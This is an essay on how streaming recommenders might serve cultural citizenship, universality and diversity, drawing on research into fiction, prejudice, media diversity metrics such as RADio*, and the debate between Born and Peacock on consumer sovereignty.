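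The most famous experiment also has the least secure result. In *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano (2013) gave people short texts and then tested how well they could recognise what others think and feel, for example by naming the emotion in a photograph of someone's eyes. Readers of literary fiction did better than readers of popular fiction or non-fiction. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) repeated the test with 792 people and found no such advantage. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018), who repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, could not reproduce the result either. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir (2018) pooled 14 studies of fiction and social understanding and found an average effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. Even that small gain is in a skill, and someone who becomes better at reading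 faces can remain just as hostile to immigrants.

Studies that measured attitudes directly are more encouraging. Sohad Murrar and Markus Brauer (2018), in *Entertainment-Education Effectively Reduces Prejudice*, assigned 193 white participants to watch either *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, a Canadian sitcom about a Muslim community, or *Friends*. Those who watched *Little Mosque* showed less prejudice against Arabs and Muslims afterwards, and still did four weeks later. In a second experiment, a four-minute music video with likeable Muslims reduced prejudice more than two established prejudice-reduction exercises did. The effect was larger among people who identified with the characters. But Murrar and Brauer chose material that portrayed Muslims as likeable, and a catalogue also contains a lot of material that doesn't portray them that way.

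The evidence for music is thinner. In *Music Listening Evokes Implicit Affiliation*, Jonna Vuoskoski, Eric Clarke and Tia DeNora (2017) played Indian or West African popular music to 61 people, then measured their unconscious preferences with a timed sorting task. Listeners tended to favour the group whose music they had heard, but only if they scored high on empathy. If this holds up, the music does little for less empathetic listeners, who need it more. Félix Neto and colleagues (2016) found that prejudice against dark-skinned people fell among Portuguese pupils whose music lessons included songs from Cape Verde, compared with other pupils. A teacher led these lessons over a period of months, so they resemble a school course more than a playlist.

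The most informative study is a year-long field experiment in Rwanda by the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009). Groups in some communities listened to a radio soap opera about conflict and reconciliation between two fictional villages, while groups elsewhere heard one about health. The reconciliation story changed some of its listeners' behaviour and their sense of what other people considered normal, for instance about intermarriage, but it had little effect on their personal beliefs about prejudice and violence. Like Arias's result, this fits Warner's account better than Nussbaum's, because listeners seem to have responded more to what they thought their neighbours accepted than to any change in their own beliefs.

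Discussion does not always help, and a forum like Hall's can evidently make matters worse. In a later experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Paluck (2010) added a talk show to a similar soap opera in some regions to encourage listeners to discuss it. Those listeners discussed it more, but also became less tolerant and less willing to help people they disliked.

Paluck and colleagues (2021) reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice. The average effect was about 0.36 standard deviations, but larger studies found smaller effects, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results had often gone unpublished. Most of the experiments tested brief interventions and gave little evidence of how long any change would last.

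Art can also produce hatred. The economist Desmond Ang (2023) followed the film *The Birth of a Nation*, which glorified the Ku Klux Klan, as it toured the United States from 1915. Lynchings and race riots rose sharply in counties when the film arrived there. This shows why Born insists that minorities should represent themselves, and why the number of works about a group would be a poor metric. It isn't evidence against encounters with Black Americans' own culture, because they did not make the film.

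These experiments therefore support only a weaker version of the premise, that sympathetic stories and songs can improve attitudes a little, particularly when people identify with the characters or know that others are listening too. None of them tested what happens when a recommender adds unfamiliar works to the lists of people who are free to skip them. This is too little evidence to promise that better recommendations will make a society more tolerant. But the case for cultural citizenship doesn't depend entirely on that promise. For Rosaldo and Pakulski, minorities have a right to take part and be visible whether or not this improves anyone else, just as people have a right to vote even if they vote badly.

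### What is anyone owed?

A right needs definite content, but de Jong thinks the meaning of cultural citizenship is "diffuse at best". She shows that European institutions have used the idea in opposite ways, both to make room for difference and to ask newcomers to give some of it up. In 2007 a Dutch advisory council described culture as the glue that keeps citizens together, and wanted cultural policy to encourage people to accept diversity. Yet the Netherlands, like Britain and Germany, also introduced tests in which immigrants had to show that they understood the country's way of life. The sociologist Gerard Delanty (2003) makes a similar distinction in *Citizenship as a learning process*, contrasting cultural citizenship, in which individuals and whole societies learn and change, with the "disciplinary" kind, which reduces learning to citizenship classes.

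One reply is that Marshall's social rights were just as vague. Nobody could work out a school-leaving age from the right to a civilised life, but parliaments settled on one and later changed it. This is a fair answer for a country with a parliament and a broadcasting regulator, but it is less helpful for a streaming company, which would have to define its own duties and judge whether it had met them.

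A better reply separates the purpose of a cultural right from its content. *Cultural Success*, a paper by the political theorist Alan Patten, sets out two possibilities. People might have a right to have their culture succeed, for example by reaching some minimum level or doing as well as comparable cultures. Or the wish to see one's culture succeed might be the reason for giving people cultural rights, even though those rights are to something other than success. The first possibility cannot work for music, because a service could guarantee Welsh-language singers a fixed number of fans only by forcing people to like them.

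On the second, a service could owe Welsh-language singers specific duties, such as carrying their recordings on the same terms as other people's, labelling the language correctly, and recommending the songs to some listeners who have never played anything in Welsh. A singer or a regulator with access to the data could check each of these, and the service would have done its duty even if most of the new listeners skipped the songs. People who know the music would still have to judge whether the songs receive the dignified treatment that Pakulski wanted, which is harder to check. But these duties rule out the version of cultural citizenship that worries de Jong, because they fall on the service and don't require immigrants to pass a test on the majority's songs.

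## Diversity: of what, for whom, and who decides

A streaming service that accepted duties towards Welsh-language singers would soon face similar claims from Gaelic singers, women who produce electronic music and the owners of small record labels. It cannot give every group extra prominence, because the top of a list has only a few places. The principle of diversity ought to help the service choose, but people use the word for several different things, and a service can have plenty of one kind of diversity and very little of another.

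### Who makes it, what it is and who hears it

The American media scholar Philip Napoli distinguished three kinds of diversity in a 1999 article. Source diversity is variety in who makes or owns the works, content diversity is variety in the works themselves, and exposure diversity is variety in what people actually see or hear. Regulators had mostly dealt with sources, for instance by limiting how many stations one company could own, and assumed that varied content and exposure would follow.

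Ferraro and colleagues expect more varied makers to produce more varied work, but admit they may not. They count region, culture of origin and under-represented groups as source diversity, and the range of genres, differences within a genre and works at its margins as content diversity. The table compares three invented music services.

| What the service offers and what listeners play | Source diversity | Content diversity | Exposure diversity |
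|---|---|---|---|
| 40 genres, all by men signed to one company; listeners play most of the genres | Low | High | High for genres, low for makers |
| Dance-pop by women and men from 50 countries; listeners play most of the countries | High | Low | High for makers, low for genres |
| 40 genres from 50 countries; nine plays in ten go to English-language pop | High | High | Low |

The third service would look excellent to anyone who inspected only its catalogue. Recommenders have the most influence over exposure, meaning what people encounter. Natali Helberger, a scholar of information law, and her colleagues have argued that recommenders can narrow this exposure, but that designers can also use them to widen it.

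Diversity of exposure can be measured for each user or across all users. If four listeners each play a single genre, one folk, one jazz, one hip-hop and one metal, none of them hears any variety, but together they cover four genres. *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) cites experiments in which Spotify personalised its podcast recommendations. The variety of podcasts that individual users streamed fell by 11.5 per cent, while the variety across all users rose by almost 6 per cent. Spotify could truthfully have reported either a rise or a fall in diversity, depending on which level it measured.

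### Speaking to everyone, to others and among ourselves

None of these three kinds of diversity describes who is addressing whom. In her chapter in Freedman and Goblot's collection, Born thinks public broadcasters used to divide the public in two, making some programmes for the whole nation and others for minorities. She replaces this division with three modes of address. The universal mode is a channel or event for everyone. In the intercultural mode, a minority speaks to the majority and to other minorities, as in a black or Asian sitcom on a mainstream channel. The intracultural mode lets members of a minority discuss their own culture, needs and strategies.

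The same song can serve all three of Born's modes, depending on who receives it. Suppose a service has 10 listeners who regularly play Somali music and 90 who never have, and it recommends Somali songs 100 times in a week. If it sends 10 songs to each regular listener, the exchange is purely intracultural. If it sends one song to every listener, it introduces 90 people to the music but gives each regular listener only one song. Total exposure is the same in both cases, so a service that tracked only that figure could not tell which mode it was supporting. It could support both by, for example, sending one song to each newcomer and splitting extra recommendations among the regular listeners.

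Born adds that intracultural programmes must always remain open to outsiders, who may learn from them and enjoy them. On television, outsiders could come across a programme in Welsh just by changing channels. On a personalised service, they can still search for Somali music, but they will rarely do so if they don't know it exists.

She also argues that varied output depends on who gets to make it. She draws on the political philosopher Anne Phillips, who contrasted a "politics of ideas" with a "politics of presence". Under the first, a parliament of wealthy men could be diverse if its members held many different opinions. Phillips objected that some forms of exclusion end only when the excluded people are present. By analogy, Born wants broadcasters to recruit and promote people from minorities and to commission from minority-owned production companies. Her model is the film workshops that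 Channel 4 supported in the 1980s, which trained the directors Isaac Julien and John Akomfrah.

But Born doesn't think presence is enough. She concludes from recent decades in Britain that hiring more minority producers and commissioners did not by itself bring stronger portrayals of the varieties of black, Asian, Muslim, queer or disabled experience. Producers also need the freedom to experiment and to fail. This limits what a recommender can achieve. Its designers can check whether it promotes films by women, but that check would also count films by a director whose studio lets her make only safe romantic comedies.

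### Variety within one list

Researchers who build recommenders took up diversity for a different reason, to keep recommendations from boring users. In 2001 Barry Smyth and Paul McClave pointed out that systems designed to find similar items produced monotonous lists. Intra-list distance, the average difference between all pairs of items in one user's list, later became the closest thing to a standard measure of diversity.

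Suppose Ben receives four songs, one each of folk, jazz, hip-hop and metal, all by men signed to the same company. Four songs form six pairs. If a pair scores 1 when its genres differ and 0 when they match, all six pairs score 1, so the intra-list distance is 6/6 = 1, the maximum. If we compare companies instead, every pair scores 0, so the distance is 0/6 = 0. The result depends on which attribute we compare, and the formula doesn't specify which to use.

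In *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, Vrijenhoek (2026) points out that the measure also ignores everything outside the list, including what the catalogue contains and what the user has already seen. Ferraro and colleagues add that novelty measures have a similar gap, because they register that an item is new to a user but not what kind of item it is. A user's fourth true-crime podcast, from an unfamiliar presenter, could score as high on novelty as their first encounter with Ghanaian highlife.

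Companies have good reasons to use such measures anyway. According to Bengani and colleagues, Instagram varies its lists so that users don't see several posts in a row from one account, TikTok wants to avoid long runs of videos about extreme dieting, and Spotify wants to help listeners discover new tastes. All of these make the service better for the individual user, but they don't require that a minority reach the majority, and a service could achieve them all with works from a handful of producers. Bengani and colleagues note that collaborative filtering often gives each user a wide range of items drawn from a small set of sources.

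### Metrics built on theories of democracy

The most developed alternative comes from work on news recommenders. Helberger described four views of what they should do for democracy. On the liberal view, readers know best what they want. On the participatory view, everyone should learn about the same important issues in a form they can follow. On the deliberative view, readers should meet competing opinions on equal terms and in a calm tone. On the critical view, the recommender should favour marginalised voices, including angry ones. Vrijenhoek and colleagues later turned these views into five metrics, whose targets can differ from view to view.

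| Metric | What it measures | Some of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | How closely the list matches the topics or the level of difficulty the user has chosen before | Liberal: a close match. Participatory: a close match in difficulty, a looser one in topic |
| Fragmentation | How little different users' lists overlap in the stories they cover | Participatory and deliberative: low. Liberal: high is acceptable |
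| Activation | How emotional the articles are | Deliberative: low. Critical: high |
| Representation | Which opinions appear, and how often | Participatory: as in society. Deliberative: equally. Critical: the reverse of society |
| Alternative voices | How often people from minorities appear, compared with the majority | Critical: high |

Alternative voices is a ratio. Suppose the day's articles mention people from minorities 20 times and other people 80 times, and one user's list contains 3 of the minority mentions and 7 of the others. The score is 3/20 divided by 7/80, or about 1.7. A score of 1 would mean that the recommender kept the original proportions. The weakness is that a hostile article about a refugee raises the score as much as an interview with one.

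The first versions of the metrics had different scales, and only fragmentation depended on the order of the list. Vrijenhoek, Gabriel Bénédict and others then rebuilt all five as a single kind of calculation, called RADio*. The designer of a metric chooses which feature of the items to count, what to compare the list with (such as the catalogue, the user's history or other users' lists), and whether the difference should be large or small. RADio* then calculates the distance between the two sets of proportions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Items near the top of the list count for more.

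Suppose a catalogue is half pop and half folk, and a list of four songs has three pop songs and one folk song. Without weights for position, folk makes up 25 per cent of the list and the distance from the catalogue is 0.22. With NDCG's position weights, a folk song in last place makes up 17 per cent of the list and the distance rises to 0.30. Moving the song to first place raises its share to 39 per cent and cuts the distance to 0.09. Intra-list distance in its basic form would be the same for both orders.

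Not all of this carries over to culture. Representation in its original sense is hard to apply to songs, which have no opposing sides. Calibration works for films and music without change. Fragmentation is closest to the commonality metric, since both concern what users share. However, a service could achieve very low fragmentation by sending everyone the same ten chart hits.

The most useful part for cultural services is the choice of target. Suppose 70 per cent of a catalogue is in English, 20 per cent in Spanish and 10 per cent in Yoruba. A recommender could mirror those shares or give each language a third. It could also weight each language by the inverse of its share, which would give Yoruba about 61 per cent and English about 9. A service could call any of these diverse, but it would have to justify its choice with an argument about what culture is for.

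*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, 2025) later supported this point by applying RADio* to the angle from which an article presents its subject, such as immigration as a matter of crime or of economics. Dattawad and colleagues built a recommender with a setting that favours unfamiliar angles, and tested it on records from a Brazilian and a Danish news publisher. At the strongest setting, Brazilian readers received on average 1.8 new angles, but Danish readers only 0.2, mostly because the Danes had already read articles from nearly all of the 15 angles. The recommender also became less accurate at that setting. The chance that it would rank an article the reader had clicked on above one the reader had ignored fell from 78 to 67 per cent in Brazil and from 61 to 56 per cent in Denmark. The software that identified the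 angles was right for only 53 per cent of a separate set of Portuguese articles, so some of the added variety may be mislabelling. Dattawad and colleagues decline to name a correct set of proportions, because that depends on the service's goals.

Readers may not want recommenders that follow the critical view closely. According to *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025), Mattis and colleagues tested activation and alternative voices and found limited effects on users and little interest in such recommenders.

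### What practitioners mean by diversity

If theorists cannot supply a single definition of diversity, the people who run recommender systems might still share one. Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of What?*, interviewed twelve of them between December 2022 and March 2023: six at a Dutch public broadcaster, four at a library and two at a public news organisation. They gave each person 15 items from the organisation's field and asked them to pick a diverse set of five while thinking aloud, deliberately leaving "diverse" undefined.

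Eleven of the twelve interviewees tried to mix topics or genres, which is the kind of variety that intra-list distance measures. Some also looked for variety within a single item, such as a travel series that visits many places. Some thought about the user, and wanted either to help people recognise themselves in a book or to push them beyond their usual choices. Others thought about society and chose works from groups that get little attention. By that standard, a very popular programme could not be diverse. One interviewee at the library proposed five books about LGBTQ lives in different cultures and periods. This list has almost no variety of topic, but it is a sensible answer to the task.

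People in the same organisation disagreed too. Some of the library's staff were content for readers to stay with comics and manga, while others wanted to steer them towards more literary books. One employee of the broadcaster said that colleagues confused giving different people different recommendations with showing one subject from several perspectives, although a service could do the first without the second.

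Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that a standard definition is unlikely and that each organisation should work out its own. Twelve interviews in one country cannot prove this, and the 15 items steered interviewees towards certain features. But the three organisations are all public bodies with similar missions in the same small country. If they disagree this much, commercial music and film services in different countries are unlikely to agree more. Nine of the interviewees were men and eleven were white, which the researchers say is typical of people who work on recommenders in the Netherlands. Several interviewees assumed they knew what counted as a minority. Phillips's argument about presence therefore applies to the people who define diversity as well as to those who make the works.

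### Editors and value communities

Ferraro and colleagues want human editors to choose which categories of work a recommender should bring to everyone. They reject letting software find whatever is under-represented, because this may turn up material that has nothing to do with cultural diversity. The software might, for example, promote recordings of vacuum cleaners because they are rare in most people's playlists.

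An editor's personal taste would be no better, so Ferraro and colleagues make editors answerable to value communities, groups of people who share a cultural interest, such as the musicians, critics, promoters and listeners around a genre. Members differ in expertise. They broadly agree on what is good and on how the genre relates to social identities, but they constantly argue about this agreement and it keeps changing. Editors would pass on this knowledge, and their connection to the community would make their choices legitimate. They would then check how well the system had spread the chosen categories among users, and revise the list.

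Someone outside the British jazz scene might pick "jazz" as a neglected category and fill it with famous American recordings from the 1950s. Someone who knows the scene might say that those recordings don't need promoting, and that the neglected works are by young London musicians who draw on Afrobeat and grime. A critic might object that their music isn't jazz. The editor would have to take a side, but would at least understand the disagreement.

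This is a good reason to involve such communities, but nobody has yet tested the arrangement. In their experiments, Ferraro and colleagues acted as the editors and chose categories that public databases had labels for. These included female directors, non-binary musicians, independent films, and works from regions such as West Africa and Southeast Asia. They leave the effect of real editors' choices to future research.

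The nearest practical trial was at the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, where Vrijenhoek held four two-hour workshops in which technical, editorial and business staff together designed metrics for the newspaper's recommender. News organisations usually leave this work to engineers and consult editors late, if at all. The workshops involved editors early, but all the participants worked for the newspaper, so the trial does not show how outsiders could influence the outcome.

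### Do categories harden identities?

One objection is that a category such as "female artist" or "non-Western" treats a changing and disputed identity as fixed. Ferraro and colleagues raise this themselves when they criticise earlier research on fairness in recommenders for relying on ready-made definitions of genres and identities.

Their own experimental categories have the same problem. One of them, films in languages other than English, puts a French studio comedy together with a Senegalese art film. Large categories can also hide the people who most need attention. Suppose a catalogue has 100 female artists, 90 from Britain and the United States and 10 from Africa. A recommender that made listeners familiar with 40 of the British and American women and none of the African women would score 40 per cent for female artists. Editors could divide the category further, but three genders,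 ten regions and twenty genres already make 600 combinations, many of which would contain hardly any songs.

Labels can also harm the people they describe. Vrijenhoek warns against software that infers gender or ethnicity from names or text, because such systems usually assume there are only two genders and so misclassify transgender people. A singer may not want a public record of her sexuality, which could put her in danger in some countries. Another may be happy to state her gender but dislike being put on a "women in rock" playlist, because male musicians are listed simply under "rock".

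Ferraro and colleagues answer that editors and their communities would keep revising the categories. This helps with outdated labels, but leaves open what to do when a person rejects a current one. It would help more if services used only information that artists have supplied or agreed to, and used the categories to check the system's results without showing listeners the labels. The singer's song could then appear in an ordinary rock playlist, and the service could still find out whether its rock playlists leave women out.

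The objection therefore gives good reason to avoid crude or compulsory labels, but little reason to avoid categories altogether. A service that kept no record of gender could still favour men, and nobody could show it. Young's argument about disadvantaged groups applies here too.

### To whom would editors answer?

The objection about accountability is harder to meet. Ferraro and colleagues describe no procedure for appointing editors, deciding who belongs to a value community, or removing an editor the community no longer trusts. "Answerable" usually means that someone can demand an explanation and impose a consequence, and a conversation with knowledgeable fans provides neither.

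Value communities may also be part of the problem. If most of a metal scene's members think women can't play metal, an editor who follows their judgement will leave women out. Ferraro and colleagues could reply that a good editor would listen to the community's dissenters, but then the editor is relying on some other standard, such as equal treatment, and the decision's legitimacy no longer comes from the community.

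No single community can divide the limited space either. People who love Somali music can say which Somali songs deserve attention, but not whether those songs should replace Welsh folk or experimental film scores. They also don't represent the listeners who will receive the songs without asking for them. An editor would need to answer to the community for the choice of works, and to the whole public for the amount of space each category gets.

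Some organisations have found partial ways to involve the public or spread responsibility. Meese and Herbertson describe a Dutch public broadcaster that polls thousands of viewers a day about the public value of what they watched and uses the results in its recommender. At Swedish Radio, journalists label their own stories according to public service goals. Meese and Herbertson plan to have a representative sample of Australians rate news stories for their importance to society. A statistical model would then extend the ratings to unrated stories, and the results could influence the order of recommendations.

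A survey like this would suit decisions about how to share out space, because everyone affected has a chance of being asked. It would be a poor way to choose the works themselves, because people can judge whether a story about hospital waiting times matters to society, but few Australians could say which Somali records their neighbours ought to hear. Averaging the answers would also tend to favour what the majority already values, although Meese and Herbertson hope to protect minority views by modelling several kinds of citizen separately.

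A workable arrangement would probably combine the two. A representative panel could decide how much space to reserve for unfamiliar works and how to divide it, and editors with fixed terms could fill it on the advice of the relevant communities. The service would publish the categories and the reasons for them, and artists could appeal against a label or an omission to someone other than the editor who made the decision. None of this is technically difficult, and juries, arts councils and broadcasting regulators already use similar procedures. Without such an arrangement, a value community has no remedy if an editor ignores it.

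## The case for judging recommenders by these principles, and the case against

Panels, appeals and editors with fixed terms would be a lot of trouble, and a streaming company could fairly ask why it should bother. Because no charter binds Spotify, Ferraro and colleagues need an argument that begins with what recommenders do. They never set it out as a single chain, but their papers contain these steps:

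1. Recommenders influence what whole populations come to know and like.
2. No way of selecting works is neutral, so designers cannot avoid favouring some of them.
3. The distribution of culture therefore needs values of its own, as lending needs fairness.
4. Theorists of public service media have spent decades working out such values for democracies.
5. Universality, citizenship and diversity suit recommenders best, because they concern the relation between works and the public.

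The claim about influence depends on studies of what people play when recommenders change, but the claim about neutrality is easy to defend without any. A service with millions of songs can show only a few at a time. If it lists artists alphabetically, it favours ABBA over ZZ Top. If it picks at random from a catalogue that is mostly in English, most of its picks will be in English. Services also make some choices for everybody at once, for instance by never recommending songs they consider too risky. Born points out that this too creates a common experience, though all that listeners share is not being recommended those songs.

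But this proves only that designers need some standard, and predicted enjoyment is one. Most listeners would surely prefer it to alphabetical order. To show that it isn't enough, Ferraro and colleagues compare culture with lending and criminal justice, where people already expect decisions to be more than accurate. A bank's software might predict defaults well and still be unfair because it uses postcodes as a stand-in for race.

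The comparison with lending is a good reason to think that a field can need values beyond accuracy, but it doesn't settle which values culture needs. It also supports a rival standard, fairness to creators, more directly than it supports commonality. Someone whom a bank turns down has asked for something and not received it. The nearest equivalent in music is a singer whom the service never recommends. Ben, who never hears her, hasn't applied for anything. The case for shared experience therefore has to come from the arguments about cultural citizenship.

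Librarians, museum curators and arts councils have also thought about how to distribute culture, as broadcasters have. Many librarians would rather help readers find what they ask for than press books on them. Broadcasting is still the closer model for a recommender, because both present people with works they did not ask for. The library is the better model when a listener searches for a song by title.

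### Why these three principles

Diversity replaces quality, which was one of the principles in Born and Prosser's 2001 redefinition. Ferraro and colleagues choose their three principles for the sake of cultural citizenship, but Born's way of grouping the principles is another reason for the choice. Universality and citizenship describe how a service relates to its audience, independence concerns the institution, and quality and innovation describe what people make. Diversity has several meanings, so it belongs in more than one of these groups.

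Quality depends heavily on working conditions. In the collection by Freedman and Goblot, Born cites the Broadcasting Research Unit's view that the rules should "liberate rather than restrict programme makers", and that broadcasters should compete to make good programmes, not merely for ratings. A recommender receives finished songs, so it cannot give songwriters more studio time, but it can still affect quality through incentives. For example, if a service counts a play only after thirty seconds, songwriters have a reason to put the chorus first.

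Quality and innovation are also hard to measure in practice. Most services' only evidence of quality is plays, skips and ratings, so a quality score would probably become a popularity score. Innovation is just as hard to infer from listening logs, because a listener may skip a song for being new or for being bad. Leaving both out of a metric is sensible, but a recommender could then do well on all three chosen principles while promoting mediocre work. Born later brought quality and innovation back into the wider programme, as matters for editors and for the structure of the music industry.

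### How the principles limit one another

Each of the three principles is inadequate by itself. A service judged only on shared experience could send everyone the same forty chart hits. One judged only on diversity could carry music from every country but send Somali songs only to Somali listeners and Welsh songs only to Welsh speakers, so that nobody heard anything unfamiliar. Together, the two principles require that many people encounter some of the same unfamiliar works. The commonality metric combines them by counting only the categories that editors have chosen to promote.

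Citizenship gives editors a reason to choose some unfamiliar works over others. Recordings of steam trains are rarer than Somali pop, and a service could share them just as widely, but Somali pop can draw attention to people whose standing in a democracy others might overlook. However, a music service that pursued only citizenship could become a civics lesson. Universality counts against this because it includes appealing to every taste, and most people would leave a service that only tried to improve them.

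The principles don't specify how many of Ben's ten songs should be shared ones, so a service could defend one or five. They also offer little protection from political pressure. Suppose a government persuaded a service to send every listener songs from each region of the country, all by singers who support the ruling party. The service could still score well on commonality and regional diversity. The scheme would go against the spirit of citizenship, but the principle designed to prevent it is independence, which Ferraro and colleagues left out.

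### Where taste comes from

Born thinks people learn what to like from what they encounter, so a streaming service that has chosen much of what they encounter has helped to form their tastes. She therefore disagrees with the defence a streaming company might give, that people arrive with tastes and its job is only to match them.

Psychologists have found some support for this. James Cutting (2003) showed students little-known Impressionist paintings for a few seconds at a time during a lecture course, and by the end the usual preference for better-known paintings had disappeared. But exposure doesn't always make people like something more. Aaron Meskin and colleagues (2013) did the same with pictures by Thomas Kinkade, a painter of glowing cottages whom critics despise, and students liked them less the more they saw them.

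Born adds that someone has to make a song before anyone can want it, so the conditions in which musicians work limit what listeners can choose. She denies that this makes musicians better judges than their listeners. Musicians also guess what listeners want and write accordingly, which weakens her argument. It does show, however, that a log cannot record demand for music that nobody has made or that the service has never shown to anyone.

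Her account of how taste develops comes from the German literary scholar Hans Robert Jauss, who argued that readers approach a new book with a "horizon of expectations", the conventions they have learned from earlier books of its kind. A book that meets these expectations pleases readers but leaves their expectations unchanged. If a book exceeds them, readers may be puzzled at first, but as they get used to it their expectations shift, and they bring the new expectations to later books.

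Jauss's example was a pair of French novels about adultery from the late 1850s. Ernest Feydeau's *Fanny* went through thirteen editions in a year. According to Jauss, only a small circle at first appreciated the cool, impersonal narrator of Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*. As readers learned to enjoy Flaubert's manner, *Fanny* began to seem stale.

A recommender trained on that year's sales would have put *Fanny* first. It might still have found *Madame Bovary* more readers, because collaborative filtering is good at detecting unusual tastes that a few people share, but those people would first have had to discover the novel some other way. Many services now reserve some recommendations for items with little history, which partly addresses this problem. But a service that drops a song as soon as its first listeners skip it will still lose the kind of work that interested Jauss.

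Born insists that none of this favours high art, and she gives a good example from her research inside the BBC. In the late 1990s the managers of Radio 1, the BBC's main pop station, asked why a public broadcaster should play pop at all when commercial stations already did. They settled on "New Music First" and gave airtime to new British bands that commercial stations thought too risky. They consulted market research but did not treat it as decisive.

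Jauss gives services a reason to leave room for unfamiliar work, but no method for choosing it. Most songs that defy expectations will not come to be admired as *Madame Bovary* was, and often nobody can tell which ones will until years later.

### Should listeners decide?

Consumer sovereignty is the view that individual consumers' preferences should decide what is supplied. Alan Peacock, who chaired the 1986 committee on the BBC's funding, defended it carefully. That June, the Home Secretary, Douglas Hurd, told the prime minister that the committee had mapped out an "ultimate goal of a completely unregulated market" (Margaret Thatcher Foundation archive). This simplifies the report. Hurd also told Parliament that the committee had rejected advertising on the BBC for the time being (Hansard 1986).

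The Peacock Committee objected that channels funded by advertising "do not sell programmes to audiences, but audiences to advertisers", in a passage quoted in Powerbase's *Committee on Financing the BBC*. A free music service funded by advertising has the same defect, so its owners cannot easily cite the committee in their support.

Peacock restated his position in a 2004 lecture, which appears in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Public Service Broadcasting Without the BBC?* (2016). He acknowledged that consumer sovereignty is a value judgement. He argued that public policy should be based on the wishes of individuals, and that the "guardians" of the public interest should carry out those wishes rather than impose their own. He was suspicious of experts who claim to be "judges in their own case", and serving on two arts councils had not changed his mind.

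This argument looks stronger for recommenders than it did for television. Listeners can skip, search or cancel, and the service has data on what millions of them do. By Peacock's definition, an editor who gives everyone two Somali songs is a guardian who imposes her own preferences, and she may be helping her friends. The introduction to the Institute of Economic Affairs' book raises a similar worry about the council that Peacock proposed, which might serve "the articulate people who will seek to be its members". The same worry applies to value communities.

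Born's main reply is that consumer sovereignty takes tastes as given. That is a fair criticism of many recommenders, but not of Peacock, who denied that preferences are fixed. He thought viewers discover what they like through experience, and that companies make money by tempting them with new things.

A better reply is that plays are poor evidence of what consumers value. Peacock wanted viewers to pay directly for programmes so that prices would show how much they valued each one. A music subscriber pays the same whether she chooses a song she loves or lets the service run on while she cooks, and the two plays may look the same in the log.

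What people watch also affects others. As Prospect's *Peacock is back* explains, a viewer who becomes a better-informed citizen benefits everyone else but may ignore that benefit when choosing what to watch, so markets supply too few programmes of this kind. Peacock agreed, and thought many people would support cultural and educational programmes that they never watched. Because people who don't pay can't be excluded from the benefit, everyone has a reason to understate how much they want it, and voluntary payment fails. He therefore accepted a compulsory levy. Broadcasters would compete for the money, which a council would award, and representatives of viewers and listeners would hold half the council's seats.

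Consumer sovereignty could thus support shared recommendations. If most listeners, when asked as members of a public, want everyone to hear some unfamiliar music, a service that provides it is carrying out their wishes. Those wishes are hard to measure, because surveys that try to value social benefits are unreliable, as the Institute of Economic Affairs' introduction warns. Still, Peacock's argument is a stronger objection to unaccountable editors than to universality or diversity.

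Peacock and Born would disagree if the public, properly consulted, rejected the shared songs. Peacock would then have to drop them. Born could not accept this so easily, because she thinks minorities have a claim to address the majority whether or not the majority wants to listen. Data about listening could not settle this disagreement, because it depends on whether rights of this kind exist or only individual wishes count.

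### Neutrality and a rich culture

Many liberal philosophers think that a government should not take sides between ideas of a good life. Hume (2024), in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*, treats this as a rule about aims. A government may build a road that suits some people's way of life better than others', but not because it thinks that way of life is superior. By this rule, a government that promoted experimental jazz because it thought jazz lovers lived better lives would be treating everyone else as incapable of judging for themselves.

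The rule applies to states, so a private streaming service may favour jazz. It becomes relevant when a public broadcaster uses public money to apply the three principles, or when a regulator imposes them on a company.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin accepted neutrality and still defended public support for the arts. In a 1985 essay he argued that a culture has a structure, much like a language, which people use to describe and imagine ways of living. A richer structure gives everybody more to choose from, including those who never enter a gallery. He concluded that the state should protect the structure for future generations without ranking the choices people make within it. He rejected the idea that governments could fund art because looking at a Titian is a better use of time than watching football.

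Hume answers several objections from Dworkin's critics. Jonathan Quong says that most art is not a public good like clean air, because a gallery can charge for entry. Hume replies that train companies also sell tickets, yet subsidising trains gives cleaner air to people who never take one. Harry Brighouse fears that citizens will suspect favouritism when a government funds Christian art or queer theatre. Hume answers that people also suspect favouritism about new roads, and nobody concludes that governments should stop building them.

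Hume's own argument is that the arts help produce a culturally literate society, in which people can make sense of one another's histories and customs. Everyone gains from being understood by the people around them, even if they don't enjoy the art that made this possible. Ben might skip every Somali song and still benefit if his Somali neighbours and their colleagues misunderstand one another less.

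Dworkin and Hume support different parts of the case for recommenders. Dworkin's rich structure requires diversity, but it could exist in a society where each group used only its own part of the catalogue. Hume's argument also supports commonality, because literacy has to spread beyond the group whose culture it concerns. His argument requires the arts to be a reasonably effective means of spreading it, compared with options such as language teaching. The experiments on fiction and music found small and uneven effects on attitudes, but Hume's argument doesn't require attitudes to change, since a listener can learn what a song refers to without becoming more tolerant.

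Born's view of taste is harder to reconcile with neutrality. She wants recommenders to help taste develop progressively, which implies that some tastes are more developed than others. She applies this within each genre, which avoids ranking opera above hip-hop, but someone happy with the same forty songs might still ask why their taste needs to develop. A service can avoid this dispute by offering unfamiliar music to give people more choice, without claiming to improve anyone's taste. This is another reason to keep quality out of the standard, at least where the state imposes that standard.

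Other liberals would relax the rule. ArtsJournal's *liberal arts* (2026) recalls that when the United States founded its National Endowment for the Arts, liberals widely agreed that "a small dose of perfectionism" was acceptable. Perfectionism is the view that governments may promote better ways of living. The article complains that policymakers have since become so afraid of judging art that they ask only for more of it. Ori Lev takes a middle course, arguing that the state should fund the arts because people need certain conditions to nurture their capacities and the market alone does not fully provide them. This gives the state a reason to act without requiring it to decide which works are best.

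### Agreement and conflict

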